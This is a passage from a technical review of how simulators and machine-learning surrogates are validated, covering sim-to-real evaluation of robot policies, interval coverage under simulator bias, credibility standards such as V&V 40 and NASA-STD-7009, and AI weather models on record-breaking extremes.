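The order is the same in both columns, although one more real success for MolmoAct2 would have tied it with π₀.₅. Success rates were 9 to 31 points higher in simulation than in the real tests, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily.

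Hickok also reports that in 57 of the 225 pairs the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 only on the real arm. These results imply a variance, averaged over the five policies, of about 0.19 for the real outcomes and about 0.25 for the gaps between paired outcomes. Plain prediction-powered inference would therefore have been less precise than using the 45 real trials alone. The average correlation between paired outcomes is about 0.38, so even the best weight would have reduced the number of real trials needed by only about 14%. The combined score depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials, which it can do poorly even when it ranks policies perfectly by average success.

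Simulators can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared an established simulator, SimplerEnv, with published real results for five versions of robot policies. The simulator ordered 8 of the 10 pairs correctly (Kendall's τ = 0.60). Hickok cites another test of five policies, with 1,115 real trials, in which the same simulator's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one.

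A ranking is most likely to be wrong when the simulator's bias differs between policies. In the LIBERO comparison, the video model underestimated the original policy's success rate, estimating an average of 42% over four groups of tasks when the actual rate was 67%. Quevedo and colleagues then added random noise to the policy's actions. For the least noisy version, the model's estimate was 50% and the actual rate was 9%. They note that the model ranked the noisy versions correctly among themselves, but these averages would also put a policy that almost always fails above the original. The 50% is uncertain by about 15 points, so the reversal might not recur, but the bias of about 40 points is too large to be chance. The model had learned from the original policy's actions and tended to show false successes when the actions were unfamiliar. A simulator can similarly overrate a policy that has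 learned to exploit its faults.

### Why rare failures remain hard

An automated vehicle may complete almost every trip safely, and what regulators and passengers want to know is how often it doesn't. Suppose it fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000, for a reason that the simulator leaves out. The chance that 1,000 paired trips include at least one such failure is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

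In the other 90% of cases, the problem doesn't appear in the paired trips, and the corrected score is as wrong as the simulator's. If no trip in any pair, real or simulated, contains a failure, every difference between real and simulated results is zero, and the simple variance formula gives zero uncertainty for the correction.

With so few failures, a valid confidence interval is wide. When a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. A thousand safe trips therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, which is thirty times the true rate in this example. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe trips. Small robot tests have the same problem. A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a true success rate as low as 83%, by the two-sided calculation in the first survey called *Physical AI*.

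Weighting doesn't help, because testers need to see some real failures before they can estimate how well simulated failures predict them. The π₀ test with the easier positions had a mild version of this problem.

Testers can make simulated failures more common by running dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and giving each result a correspondingly smaller weight. O'Kelly and colleagues used this technique, called importance sampling, to test self-driving software in 2018. It estimates the simulator's failure rate precisely with far fewer runs, but Badithela and colleagues point out that the result may be biased because the real mix of driving conditions is hard to reproduce in simulation.

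Badithela and colleagues suggest running more of the real trials in situations where simulation and reality differ most. If testers record how much they favoured each kind of situation, they can correct for this when they average the results. This should reveal more of the failures that the simulator represents badly, but it doesn't help testers decide where to look for failures that the simulator leaves out entirely.

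## What should a statement of uncertainty contain?

A corrected success rate describes how a robot does on average, but an engineer using a surrogate to design one wing needs to know how far a single prediction could be from that wing's real drag. Many surrogates give an interval for this, such as 261 ± 8 drag counts with 95% probability. Developers usually set the interval's width using simulations held back from training, so the 95% applies to the simulated drag, not the real drag.

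### How often the interval contains the real value

Suppose the emulation error follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The interval $M \pm 1.96\sigma$ then contains the simulator's value $S$ in 95% of cases. Suppose also that the simulator's value is always too high by $b$ of these standard deviations, so $S - R = b\sigma$. The surrogate's total error is

$$M - R = (M - S) + (S - R) = \sigma(Z + b),$$

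where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The interval contains the real value $R$ when this error is at most $1.96\sigma$ in either direction, which means that $Z$ lies between $-1.96 - b$ and $1.96 - b$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that $Z$ is below $z$, the coverage is

$$\Phi(1.96 - b) - \Phi(-1.96 - b).$$

For $b = 3$ this is $\Phi(-1.04) - \Phi(-4.96) \approx 0.15$, so an interval that covers the simulator's value 95% of the time covers the real wing's value only about 15% of the time. If the simulator's errors instead varied randomly around zero from wing to wing, with a standard deviation of $3\sigma$, coverage would be about 46%.

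A more accurate surrogate makes the problem worse. In the table, the simulator is always 12 counts too high.

| Standard deviation of emulation error (counts) | 95% interval (counts) | Contains the simulator's value | Contains the real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±23.5 | 95% | 83% |
| 6 | ±11.8 | 95% | 48% |
| 4 | ±7.8 | 95% | 15% |
| 3 | ±5.9 | 95% | 2% |

The predictions improve from row to row, but the intervals shrink much faster than the total error. For the same reason, the bands that Kirsch and colleagues drew around their airfoil predictions missed most of the measurements.

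Research on spacecraft shows a similar loss of coverage. A satellite approaching another can estimate the other's position and orientation from camera images, but there are almost no labelled photographs from orbit, so networks learn from rendered images. The SPEED+ dataset contains both rendered images and photographs of a mock-up satellite, some in soft light that imitates the glow from Earth and others under a harsh lamp that imitates the Sun. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained networks on the rendered images and set their uncertainty regions to contain the true orientation 90% of the time. On new rendered images, the better networks' regions contained it 89% to 91% of the time. On photographs, the figure was 21% to 38% in soft light and 9% to 15% under the lamp.

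Dolgov's less accurate networks had much higher coverage on the photographs, 53% to 76%, but only because their regions spanned about half of all possible orientations. Coverage falls short for a slightly different reason than in the wing example. The renderer's labels are exact because it places the satellite itself, but its images lack real glare and hard shadows, so the network makes larger errors on photographs than on the images used to set its regions.

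### What the usual methods can detect

A common method, which Kirsch and colleagues used for their airfoil, is to retrain copies of a network, called an ensemble, and take the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that this spread mainly measures the randomness of training. It leaves out any bias the copies share and how the prediction would have changed with a different sample of training data. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) gives an example in which an ensemble learned a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end. The average prediction there was systematically wrong, yet the networks' disagreement stayed small.

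Ensembles can still find cases that a surrogate has learned badly. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) uses the disagreement among five networks to flag unreliable predictions. A program can then recompute those cases with the numerical solver, which removes the emulation error but not the solver's own error.

A Gaussian process gives a wider interval where simulations are sparse. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the Gaussian process's uncertainty covers the limited number of runs, imperfect interpolation between them and any random noise in the simulator. Where a deterministic simulator has already been run, the interval shrinks to almost nothing, even if the simulator's result is 12 counts too high. A Gaussian process can represent the simulator's error only if it is also fitted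 to measurements, as in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method.

Conformal prediction makes fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the network to be good. Suppose a developer holds back 99 simulations and sorts the surrogate's errors on them by size. The 95th smallest error becomes the half-width of the interval for every new prediction. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that any of the 100 cases could equally well have been the new one, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

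A real wing is not exchangeable with 99 simulated ones. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured the consequences on SPEED+ in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*. Their method gives a set of possible poses (positions and orientations) for each photograph. At a stated coverage of 90%, the sets contained the true pose for 80% of the photographs in soft light and 66% under the lamp. At a stated coverage of 80%, they contained it for only 31% and 11%. Sometimes no pose fits and the set is empty, so the user at least knows something is wrong. But at 80% stated coverage, about 41% of the photographs in each kind of light had a plausible-looking set that excluded the true pose.

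Chenni and colleagues largely repaired this by using another network to make the rendered images look like photographs before setting the width. Coverage at the 90% level rose to about 93% in both kinds of light, but the regions became larger. In two example photographs, the typical radius around each point on the satellite grew from about 11 pixels to around 100. They also trained the image network on photographs from the same collection as the test, which they call a favourable setting. The repair works because a change in lighting doesn't alter the satellite's pose, so the labels stay correct. It wouldn't help with drag, where the label is wrong.

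Developers could instead set the width from real measurements, provided that the measured cases resemble those in which engineers will use the surrogate. But with few measurements, the result depends heavily on luck, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows for surrogates. With 19 measurements, the 95% half-width is the largest of the 19 errors. There is a $0.9^{19} \approx 14\%$ chance that all 19 come from the smallest 90% of possible errors, in which case the interval's real coverage is below 90%.

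Some methods predict the error of each calculation from its residual, the amount by which an approximate solution fails to satisfy the equations. Freno and Carlberg (2018), in *Machine-learning error models for approximate solutions to parameterized systems of nonlinear equations*, trained regression models to predict the error from a small sample of the residual's elements. Their best models accounted for more than 99.6% of the variation in the error on new cases. The predicted errors are signed, so they can also be used to correct the approximate solutions. But the models learn the difference from an accurate solution of the same equations. An exact solution of the wrong equations would have zero residual and a predicted error close to zero. *Error modeling for surrogates of dynamical systems using machine learning* has the same limit, since its models were trained on pairs of surrogate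 and high-fidelity simulations of oil and water flowing underground.

Of these measures, only the spread between independent codes can reveal part of the model-form error, and it misses errors that the codes share. It also stops working once developers train a model to reduce it. Particle physicists often estimate the uncertainty in a theory from the difference between two simulation codes, and some train networks to give similar answers on both. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (2021) found that this can make the estimated uncertainty far too small. A third code, not used in training, showed the larger error.

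### A bias, an interval or a distribution?

None of these methods measures an error that all the training data share, so engineers have to estimate it from a few measurements and their knowledge of the physics. They can then express it in several ways.

If the measurements consistently show an error of the same sign and similar size, the simplest approach is to state the bias and subtract it. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, strongly recommend this for measuring instruments. Where a correction isn't practical, they ask for the standard uncertainty, the bias with its sign, and an asymmetric interval. Their advice applies directly to simulators.

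The following example shows why a bias doesn't belong in a root sum of squares. Suppose a surrogate predicts 261 counts, measurements have shown that this is 10 counts too high, and the remaining standard uncertainty is 5 counts. The table compares four 95% intervals, each with a half-width of two standard uncertainties before any allowance for the bias.

| Treatment of the bias | Interval (counts) | Width | Contains the real value |
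|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 251 to 271 | 20 | 50% |
| Combine it with the half-width: $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$ | 247 to 275 | 28 | 80% |
| Combine it with the standard uncertainty, then double: $2\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2}$ | 239 to 283 | 45 | 99% |
| Subtract it | 241 to 261 | 20 | 95% |

A known bias has one sign, so both root-sum-of-squares intervals waste half their width on values above 261 that the measurements make unlikely.

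The argument against subtracting a bias is that the bias may not apply to the next case. A turbulence model that overpredicts drag by 10 counts on one wing may overpredict it by 3 on another. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its handbook that laboratories sometimes leave a bias uncorrected because they don't fully understand it or can't reproduce it.

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, prefer to express model-form error as an interval because its value is fixed but unknown. They give only the limits and treat no value between them as more likely than another. They reserve probability distributions for quantities that vary, such as the lengths of parts from a factory. For conditions without measurements, they fit a regression to the errors at measured conditions and use its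 prediction interval.

Stating a simulator's error as a range or as a probability distribution can lead to very different results. In one example, a surrogate predicts an average drag of 261 counts for a wing design, wings from the factory vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3 counts, and a contract sets a limit of 264. If the simulator overestimates drag by 0 to 15 counts, the real average is between 246 and 261, and the chance that a given wing exceeds the limit is between almost 0% and 16%. If the engineer assumes that every error from 0 to 15 counts is equally probable, the chance becomes 1.7%. The customer then sees a much more reassuring number, although the engineer has learned nothing new about the simulator.

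Intervals have their own drawbacks. Their limits are also a judgement, and an interval with a limit of 15 counts treats an error of 14.9 as fully possible and one of 15.1 as impossible. Intervals also grow quickly when many are added together. Ten separate errors of up to 1 count each can total up to 10 counts, although all ten are unlikely to be at their limits with the same sign.

A distribution avoids these problems and can reflect that large errors are rarer than small ones. It is also the only one of the three that gives a single probability, such as Livermore's forecast of the chance of ignition. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) combines a distribution with conformal prediction. It draws imaginary simulator errors from a flexible distribution, adds them to simulated outputs and uses the results to set the width of its intervals. The intervals then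 allow for model-form error, but only as well as the imaginary errors represent it.

Critics object that a distribution can turn ignorance into confidence. Suppose two satellites will collide if they pass within 20 metres of each other, and the best estimate is a direct hit. If the uncertainty in their relative position has a standard deviation of 10 metres in each direction, the calculated chance of collision is 86%. If the standard deviation is a kilometre, the probability spreads over a much larger area and the chance falls to 0.02%, so poorer tracking makes the satellites look safer. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) attributes this to the practice of treating lack of knowledge as random variation, and *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) explains that no probabilistic method is immune. However, the theorem proves only that some false statements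 will reliably receive a high probability, not that the statement an engineer cares about is one of them. The 2017 paper treats this as something to check case by case.

A distribution for a shared error also needs care when it covers many predictions. Suppose an engineer thinks the simulator's bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of $3\sigma$, and adds it in quadrature to the emulation error. The 95% interval is then $M \pm 6.2\sigma$. It contains the true value 95% of the time, averaged over all the simulators the engineer might have had. But the engineer has one simulator, and its bias is the same for every wing. There is about a 4% chance that the bias exceeds $6.2\sigma$ in either direction, and then more than half of the intervals are wrong. A reader of "95%" might instead expect the failures to be spread evenly across wings.

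Roy and Oberkampf also object to combining numerical errors in quadrature, because these errors behave like biases rather than random noise. V&V 20, however, includes numerical uncertainty in its root sum of squares. That is defensible for a single comparison, where the signs of several unrelated errors are unknown, but much less so for a thousand predictions on the same grid.

A statement of uncertainty needs to specify whether an error is shared between conditions, since averaging several predictions doesn't reduce a shared error. Particle physicists face the same question when they combine measurements. *A simultaneous unbinned differential cross section measurement of twenty-four Z+jets kinematic observables* (2024), from the ATLAS experiment at CERN, by default treats each systematic error as fully shared across the data. It warns that this assumption may be wrong when the error comes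 from the difference between two codes, because nobody knows how that difference is correlated.

The choice between a stated bias, an interval and a distribution should depend on the evidence about the simulator's error. A stated bias is appropriate when several measurements have confirmed the error in similar conditions, and an interval when there are only a few scattered comparisons. A distribution is easiest to defend when the simulator's errors have been recorded on many comparable cases.

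### Two proposals from 2026

*Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems* (Roohi, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for surrogates of very thin gases, such as those in vacuum pumps or around satellites. The standard separates three comparisons: the surrogate with its simulator, the simulator with experiment, and the surrogate with experiment. Authors would state which of these they have made. If they have compared the surrogate only with its simulator, they would call it a "solver surrogate" and name the solver in every claim about accuracy.

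Roohi also wants authors to plot the surrogate's results as a band instead of a line when comparing them with experiment. The flow depends strongly on the accommodation coefficient, which measures how fully molecules adjust to a wall when they bounce off it. Measured values are uncertain by several per cent to tens of per cent, depending on the state of the surface. The band should show the spread of the surrogate's results over that range. Roohi warns that if authors first tune the coefficient to fit the same experiment, nobody can tell validation from fitting.

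The band covers only the wall's uncertainty and not, for example, errors in the model of how molecules collide. Roohi's checklist includes which comparisons authors made but not how large the model-form error was. Still, the label alone would prevent a common misreading and requires no new experiments.

*Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning* (Wilke, 2026) proposes that each training example include the original observation, such as a photograph of a bracket, the complete simulation built from it, the result, and a verification and validation record. The record would contain grid-convergence checks, comparisons with known analytical limits, differences from physical measurements, and an expert's approval. Each uncertain input would have an interval where nothing has been calibrated and a distribution where a best estimate exists.

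Such records would let developers leave out poorly converged runs. They would also show where measurements support the training data and how little of it has that support. Kulkarni and colleagues, for example, had tunnel data for only one of their aircraft shapes, so the measurement field would be empty for nearly all of their runs. Wilke expects a surrogate to inherit "known coverage" from these records, which goes too far for now. Wilke acknowledges that when an AI agent builds the simulation from one photograph, the uncertainty ranges are the agent's own estimates, and nobody has checked how often they contain the true value.

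### An example

The table shows a statement of uncertainty for an invented surrogate. It lists each error with the comparison it is based on, because terms such as "model form error" are not used consistently.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Drag of a new airliner wing and fuselage: 261 counts predicted |
| Conditions | Mach 0.85, lift coefficient 0.50, Reynolds number 40 million |
| Source of training data | 2,000 RANS runs of one code with one turbulence model |
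| Emulation error, against the same code | At most 3 counts for 95% of 200 held-out runs |
| Numerical error, against a finer grid | At most 2 counts, from three grids on each of four designs; treated as an interval |
| Model-form error, against experiment | Simulator 2 to 18 counts too high, 10 on average. In tunnel tests of one older wing at eight conditions, it was 6 to 14 counts too high, with a validation uncertainty of 4 |
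| Validation domain | The older wing only; Mach 0.80 to 0.85, lift coefficient 0.40 to 0.55, Reynolds number 5 million |
| Outside the validation domain | The new wing's shape and the flight Reynolds number |
| Estimate for the real wing | 251 counts, with a range of 238 to 264 and no stated probability |
| Not assessed | Bending of the wing in flight, the effect of the tunnel mount, separated flow, and whether the simulator's error is the same for neighbouring designs |

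The range runs from $261 - 18 - 3 - 2 = 238$ to $261 - 2 + 3 + 2 = 264$. This adds the worst cases together and counts some numerical error twice, because the validation uncertainty already includes it, so the range is probably wider than necessary for a wing like the older one. It could be too narrow for the new wing, since no measurement shows that the simulator's error stays the same when the shape and the Reynolds number change.

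A report based on the held-out runs alone would have given 261 ± 3 counts, an interval entirely above the best estimate of 251. The full statement also shows where more work would help. Halving the emulation error would narrow the range from 26 counts to 23. Testing the new wing in a tunnel at the design condition, with the same validation uncertainty of 4 counts, would narrow it to 18.

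## How much validation is enough for a given use?

The invented wing in the last example had an estimated drag of 251 counts, with a range of 238 to 264. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on how the estimate will be used. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers built a standard for medical devices, V&V 40 (2018), around this idea. In ASME's summary, a model's credibility should be in proportion to how heavily a decision relies on it as evidence and to the consequences if the decision is wrong.

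Analysts who follow V&V 40 first write down the question they must answer and the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will contribute to the answer. They then judge the model's influence on the decision and the harm a wrong decision could do, which together make up the model risk. For each kind of evidence, such as grid refinement or the number of physical samples tested, they list options from weak to strong and pick one that suits the risk. Finally, they decide whether the evidence is adequate. If it isn't, they can gather more or rely on the model less.

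ASME's worked example, VVUQ 40.1, concerns the tibial tray, the metal plate of a knee implant that sits on the shin bone. Engineers simulate a standard fatigue test to find which size of tray is most likely to crack, and the laboratory then tests that size. A wrong choice could have serious consequences because a weaker size could reach patients untested, but the model is not the only evidence, since one size is still physically tested. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) applies the same steps to a simulated patient on a ventilator. Its context of use is limited to preclinical testing of software that automatically weans patients off the ventilator.

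### Two uses of one surrogate

The method also works outside medicine, and ASME's brochure recommends V&V 40 to carmakers. Suppose two teams at an aircraft manufacturer want to use the same drag surrogate. One team needs to narrow 200 wing shapes down to three for wind-tunnel models. The other proposes to calculate how much fuel a new aircraft needs for ocean crossings, without any tunnel or flight tests. The second proposal is a deliberately extreme example, since no regulator would accept it.

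| | Choosing three shapes for the tunnel | Calculating fuel for ocean crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the surrogate | Low, because tunnel tests follow | Complete |
| Result of a wrong answer | A wasted tunnel model, or a better shape overlooked | An aircraft that may run short of fuel |
| Accuracy that matters | Differences in drag between shapes | The real drag of one wing in flight |
| Evidence that the surrogate matches its simulator | Error on held-out runs, and new simulations of the ten best shapes | The same, at every flight condition in the fuel tables |
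| Evidence that the simulator matches reality | Past tunnel tests in which it ranked similar shapes correctly | Tunnel tests of this wing and flight tests of this aircraft, with stated uncertainties |

If the simulator overestimates drag by 10 counts for every shape, the first team is unaffected, because the error cancels in the comparison. The second team could have a serious problem if the real drag is 10 counts higher than its tables assume. That is about 4% of the drag, and fuel burn in cruise is roughly proportional to drag. On a ten-hour flight, the aircraft would burn about 24 minutes' worth of extra fuel, most of the half-hour final reserve that airliners carry.

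The surrogate's score on held-out simulations is the same in both columns, but it is most of the evidence the first team needs and only a small part of what the second needs. The second team could also lower the risk by changing how it uses the surrogate. If test pilots measured fuel burn at several speeds and the surrogate only estimated the values in between, the team would rely on it much less and could accept weaker evidence.

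V&V 40 doesn't specify how many tunnel tests are enough. ASME describes it as a framework for making assessments with "sound engineering judgment", and two careful teams could rate the same use differently. The people doing the rating often want to use the model, so an outside reviewer is most useful at this step.

### Scales and checklists

Other schemes grade the evidence itself. The best known is the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) by Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, published in 2007 by Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons. Assessors give a simulation a level from 0 to 3 on each of six elements: geometric fidelity, quality of the physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification. At level 0, the evidence is little more than the analyst's judgement, which may be enough for early exploration. Level 3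 requires thorough, independently reviewed evidence and is suitable for certifying something dangerous.

Two of the six elements make little sense for a neural network, which has no geometry or equations of its own. Erin Acquesta of Sandia proposed replacing geometry with data representation (whether the training data cover the intended use) and physics with domain-aware training (whether the network preserves the physics that matters). Kirsch and colleagues used this version for their airfoil surrogate. They also wrote a datasheet recording the training data's origin, purpose and limits, so that users needn't ask the developers. They found that the surrogate inherited most of its error from the parent simulation, which they would have missed if they had assessed only the network.

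NASA developed its own scale, in the standard NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers had assessed the foam strike on its wing partly with a simple model fitted to tests on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. In the 2008 version of the standard, reviewers score eight factors from 0 to 4, including verification, validation, the quality of the inputs, the model's history of use and the qualifications of the people running it.

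*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes similar tools from industry, including a "spider chart" of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Such charts are useful mainly because they show each score separately. If the scores were averaged, a simulation with the highest score for verification and none for validation would look acceptable, even though nobody had compared it with anything real.

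Barna Szabó, whose company sells simulation software, argues that the ASME and NASA standards assess whether people carried out the right activities, so complying with them doesn't establish that the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. This is a fair objection to a checklist that only records whether a validation took place. It is weaker against V&V 40 when analysts set the required accuracy before they see the comparison, because the result can then fall short of it.

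Researchers have also drawn up a list specifically for machine learning in science. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, make 16 recommendations in four groups:

- **Problem definition:** state the model's purpose, its domains, its quantities of interest and the reasons for its structure.
- **Verification:** test the code on idealised problems, then measure its accuracy on realistic ones.
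- **Validation:** tune the inputs probabilistically, compare the model with purpose-specific requirements and quantify the uncertainty of its predictions.
- **Continuous credibility building:** document the data, how it was processed and how the developers chose the network's settings, test sensitivity and software, compare alternatives and explain how the model predicts.

The second item, which asks developers to specify four domains separately, may be the most useful for surrogates. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate the domains with a model of Greenland's Humboldt Glacier. The verification domain contains simple problems with known solutions. In the calibration domain, researchers tune the friction under the ice to match measured surface speeds. In the validation domain, they check the tuned model against the recent retreat of the grounding line, where the glacier leaves the bed and starts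 to float. In the application domain, they predict how much mass the glacier will lose by 2100. The processes get more complicated from each domain to the next, while the data get scarcer.

### A checklist in use

*Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators* (Morrow, Crockett and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a list can work in practice. It describes a surrogate for a simulator that couples a spreading fire to the atmosphere. The surrogate takes a map of how long each place has been burning and predicts the smoke. Its training and test data came from 7,339 simulated snapshots of fires in the Upper Rio Grande watershed. In an appendix, the team goes through all 16 recommendations, ticks 15 and marks one "not applicable". Jakeman is a co-author, so the team knew the list.

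The tick for "validate model against purpose-specific requirements" refers to the surrogate's scores on held-out simulations. Jakeman and colleagues had defined validation as a comparison with independent observational data, and by that definition the surrogate has not been validated. Probabilistic calibration is marked "not applicable" on the grounds that there was no inverse problem to solve, yet the paper lists calibrating the model against observations as future work.

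The headline comparison has a similar flaw. Morrow and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and simulated smoke as the shared area divided by the combined area. Their surrogate scored 0.65, which they contrast with 0.15 for an earlier model. But the earlier model was tested against a real 2015 bushfire in Australia, while the surrogate was tested against the simulator that produced its training data. The two tests differ too much to show which model is better.

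Morrow and colleagues did run an informative test of a change in conditions. When they trained a version only on medium-drought simulations and tested it on low and high drought, the typical overlap fell from 0.61 to about 0.3. They describe the result as essentially uninformative and plan to train on the full range of conditions. One paper can't show how widely researchers follow the recommendations, but it does show that authors who take them seriously can mark "validation" as done without a measurement.

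### What the rules require

No ASME standard yet covers this gap. As of March 2026, ASME has standards or guides for solid mechanics, fluid dynamics, nuclear systems, medical devices and manufacturing, but none for machine learning. The closest is VVUQ 60.1, a questionnaire for choosing simulation software, which also applies to software built on empirical data. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page lists a subcommittee responsible for machine learning, VVUQ 70.

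Joshua Kaizer, who chairs VVUQ 70 and reviews reactor safety models at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, outlined a framework in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. It covers only models that predict physical values. Kaizer argues that most existing frameworks grew out of experience and expert judgement, so they may miss new kinds of error. His framework starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and assessors ask whether the evidence supports each one.

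Kaizer also reverses the usual order by treating a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which the modeller knows more than the current data reveal. This suits surrogates because a drag surrogate and the RANS code behind it would be assessed with the same questions, and the code's known equations would count as extra evidence instead of exempting it. It is hard to judge from an outline whether a few axioms can be specific enough to reject a bad model.

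The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further with physics models than with neural networks. In 2023 it finalised a document called *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which recommends that companies use V&V 40. The agency wrote it because submissions "often lack a clear rationale for why models can be considered credible", a complaint in the draft that Lenz (2022) quotes under the same title. But the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. If a network replaces a blood-flow simulation, the guidance therefore covers the simulation but probably not the network on its own.

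In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes a seven-step process that closely resembles V&V 40 in tying credibility to a context of use and scaling it to model risk. Steps four to six are to write a credibility plan, carry it out and record the results, and *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) recommends getting regulators' comments on the plan early. The guidance was still a non-binding draft in mid-October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026).

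Vehicle regulators face the question more directly, because manufacturers want to replace real miles with simulated ones. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles accepts simulated tests if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing their results with physical tests.

### Beyond the record

All these schemes become harder to apply when the intended use lies outside tested conditions. Weather is one of the few fields where researchers can measure what happens then, because weather records are broken somewhere every day and the forecasts made beforehand are saved.

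Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. For 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared HRES, the European physics-based model, with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The AI models generally did better on ordinary days, but HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped. They concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

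Part of that pattern would appear even with a perfect forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so it predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, so they predict the median, which is the same as the average on a bell curve. Suppose the possible temperatures for tomorrow follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. On such days, when the record is broken, the temperature averages about 41.1 °C, so this ideal forecast is about 3 degrees too low. When the temperature passes 42 °C, it averages about 42.7 °C, and the forecast is about 4.7 degrees too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues make the general argument that choosing cases because they turned out extreme produces an underprediction that grows with the margin.

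The effect doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES were one random draw from the same bell curve, it would also average 38 on those days and fall short by as much. The choice of reference is another part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, the reanalysis that trained them, but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against the same reference. On heat and cold records picked out by ERA5, all three AI models beat HRES when the reference was ERA5, and HRES beat them when it was the operational analysis. Ordinary temperatures showed the same reversal. Zhang and colleagues had made a similar check with operational versions of two AI models, but only against the operational analysis, where HRES won.

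HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records with every reference tested. This is the strongest evidence that these AI models perform poorly outside the range of their training data.

Forecasters increasingly use ensembles, which can assign some probability to a record even when their average stays below it. Zhang and Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspected probabilistic AI models would have similar limits. Results for heat since then mostly suggest otherwise. Wessel and colleagues counted how often a record in 2022 was hotter than every member of an ensemble, which would have left anyone relying on the ensemble without warning.

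| Ensemble | Records above every member, against the operational analysis | Against weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based (ECMWF) | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| Physics-based, after statistical correction | 9–16% | not reported |
| GenCast, operational version | 11–21% | 50–52% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 50–52% |

The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the raw physics-based ensemble, but they still missed about half of those that stations recorded. After a simple statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the physics-based ensemble missed about as many as the AI ensembles. On a score for record heat three days ahead that also penalises false alarms, the corrected ensemble improved on the raw one by 14%, GenCast by 21% and WeatherNext 2 by 24%.

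Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appear in both. The same forecast can therefore count as a hit against one reference and a false alarm against the other.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts further beyond the records, measuring the distance in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18% to 34% at the record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. The larger lead is weak evidence that the AI models extrapolate well, because only 28 heat cases were that extreme, many perhaps from the same events. On those cases, WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's overall lead came from the days when no such heat arrived, because the physics-based ensemble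 predicted it about eight times too often.

Some of those false alarms may be an artefact, because ERA5 defines the records and the physics-based ensemble has a slightly different climate. When scored against the operational analysis, three of the four AI ensembles were generally worse than the physics-based ensemble at the heat record, but mostly better at greater distances from the record. Results for wind were mixed even against ERA5, where the smallest AI model was 29% worse at the record.

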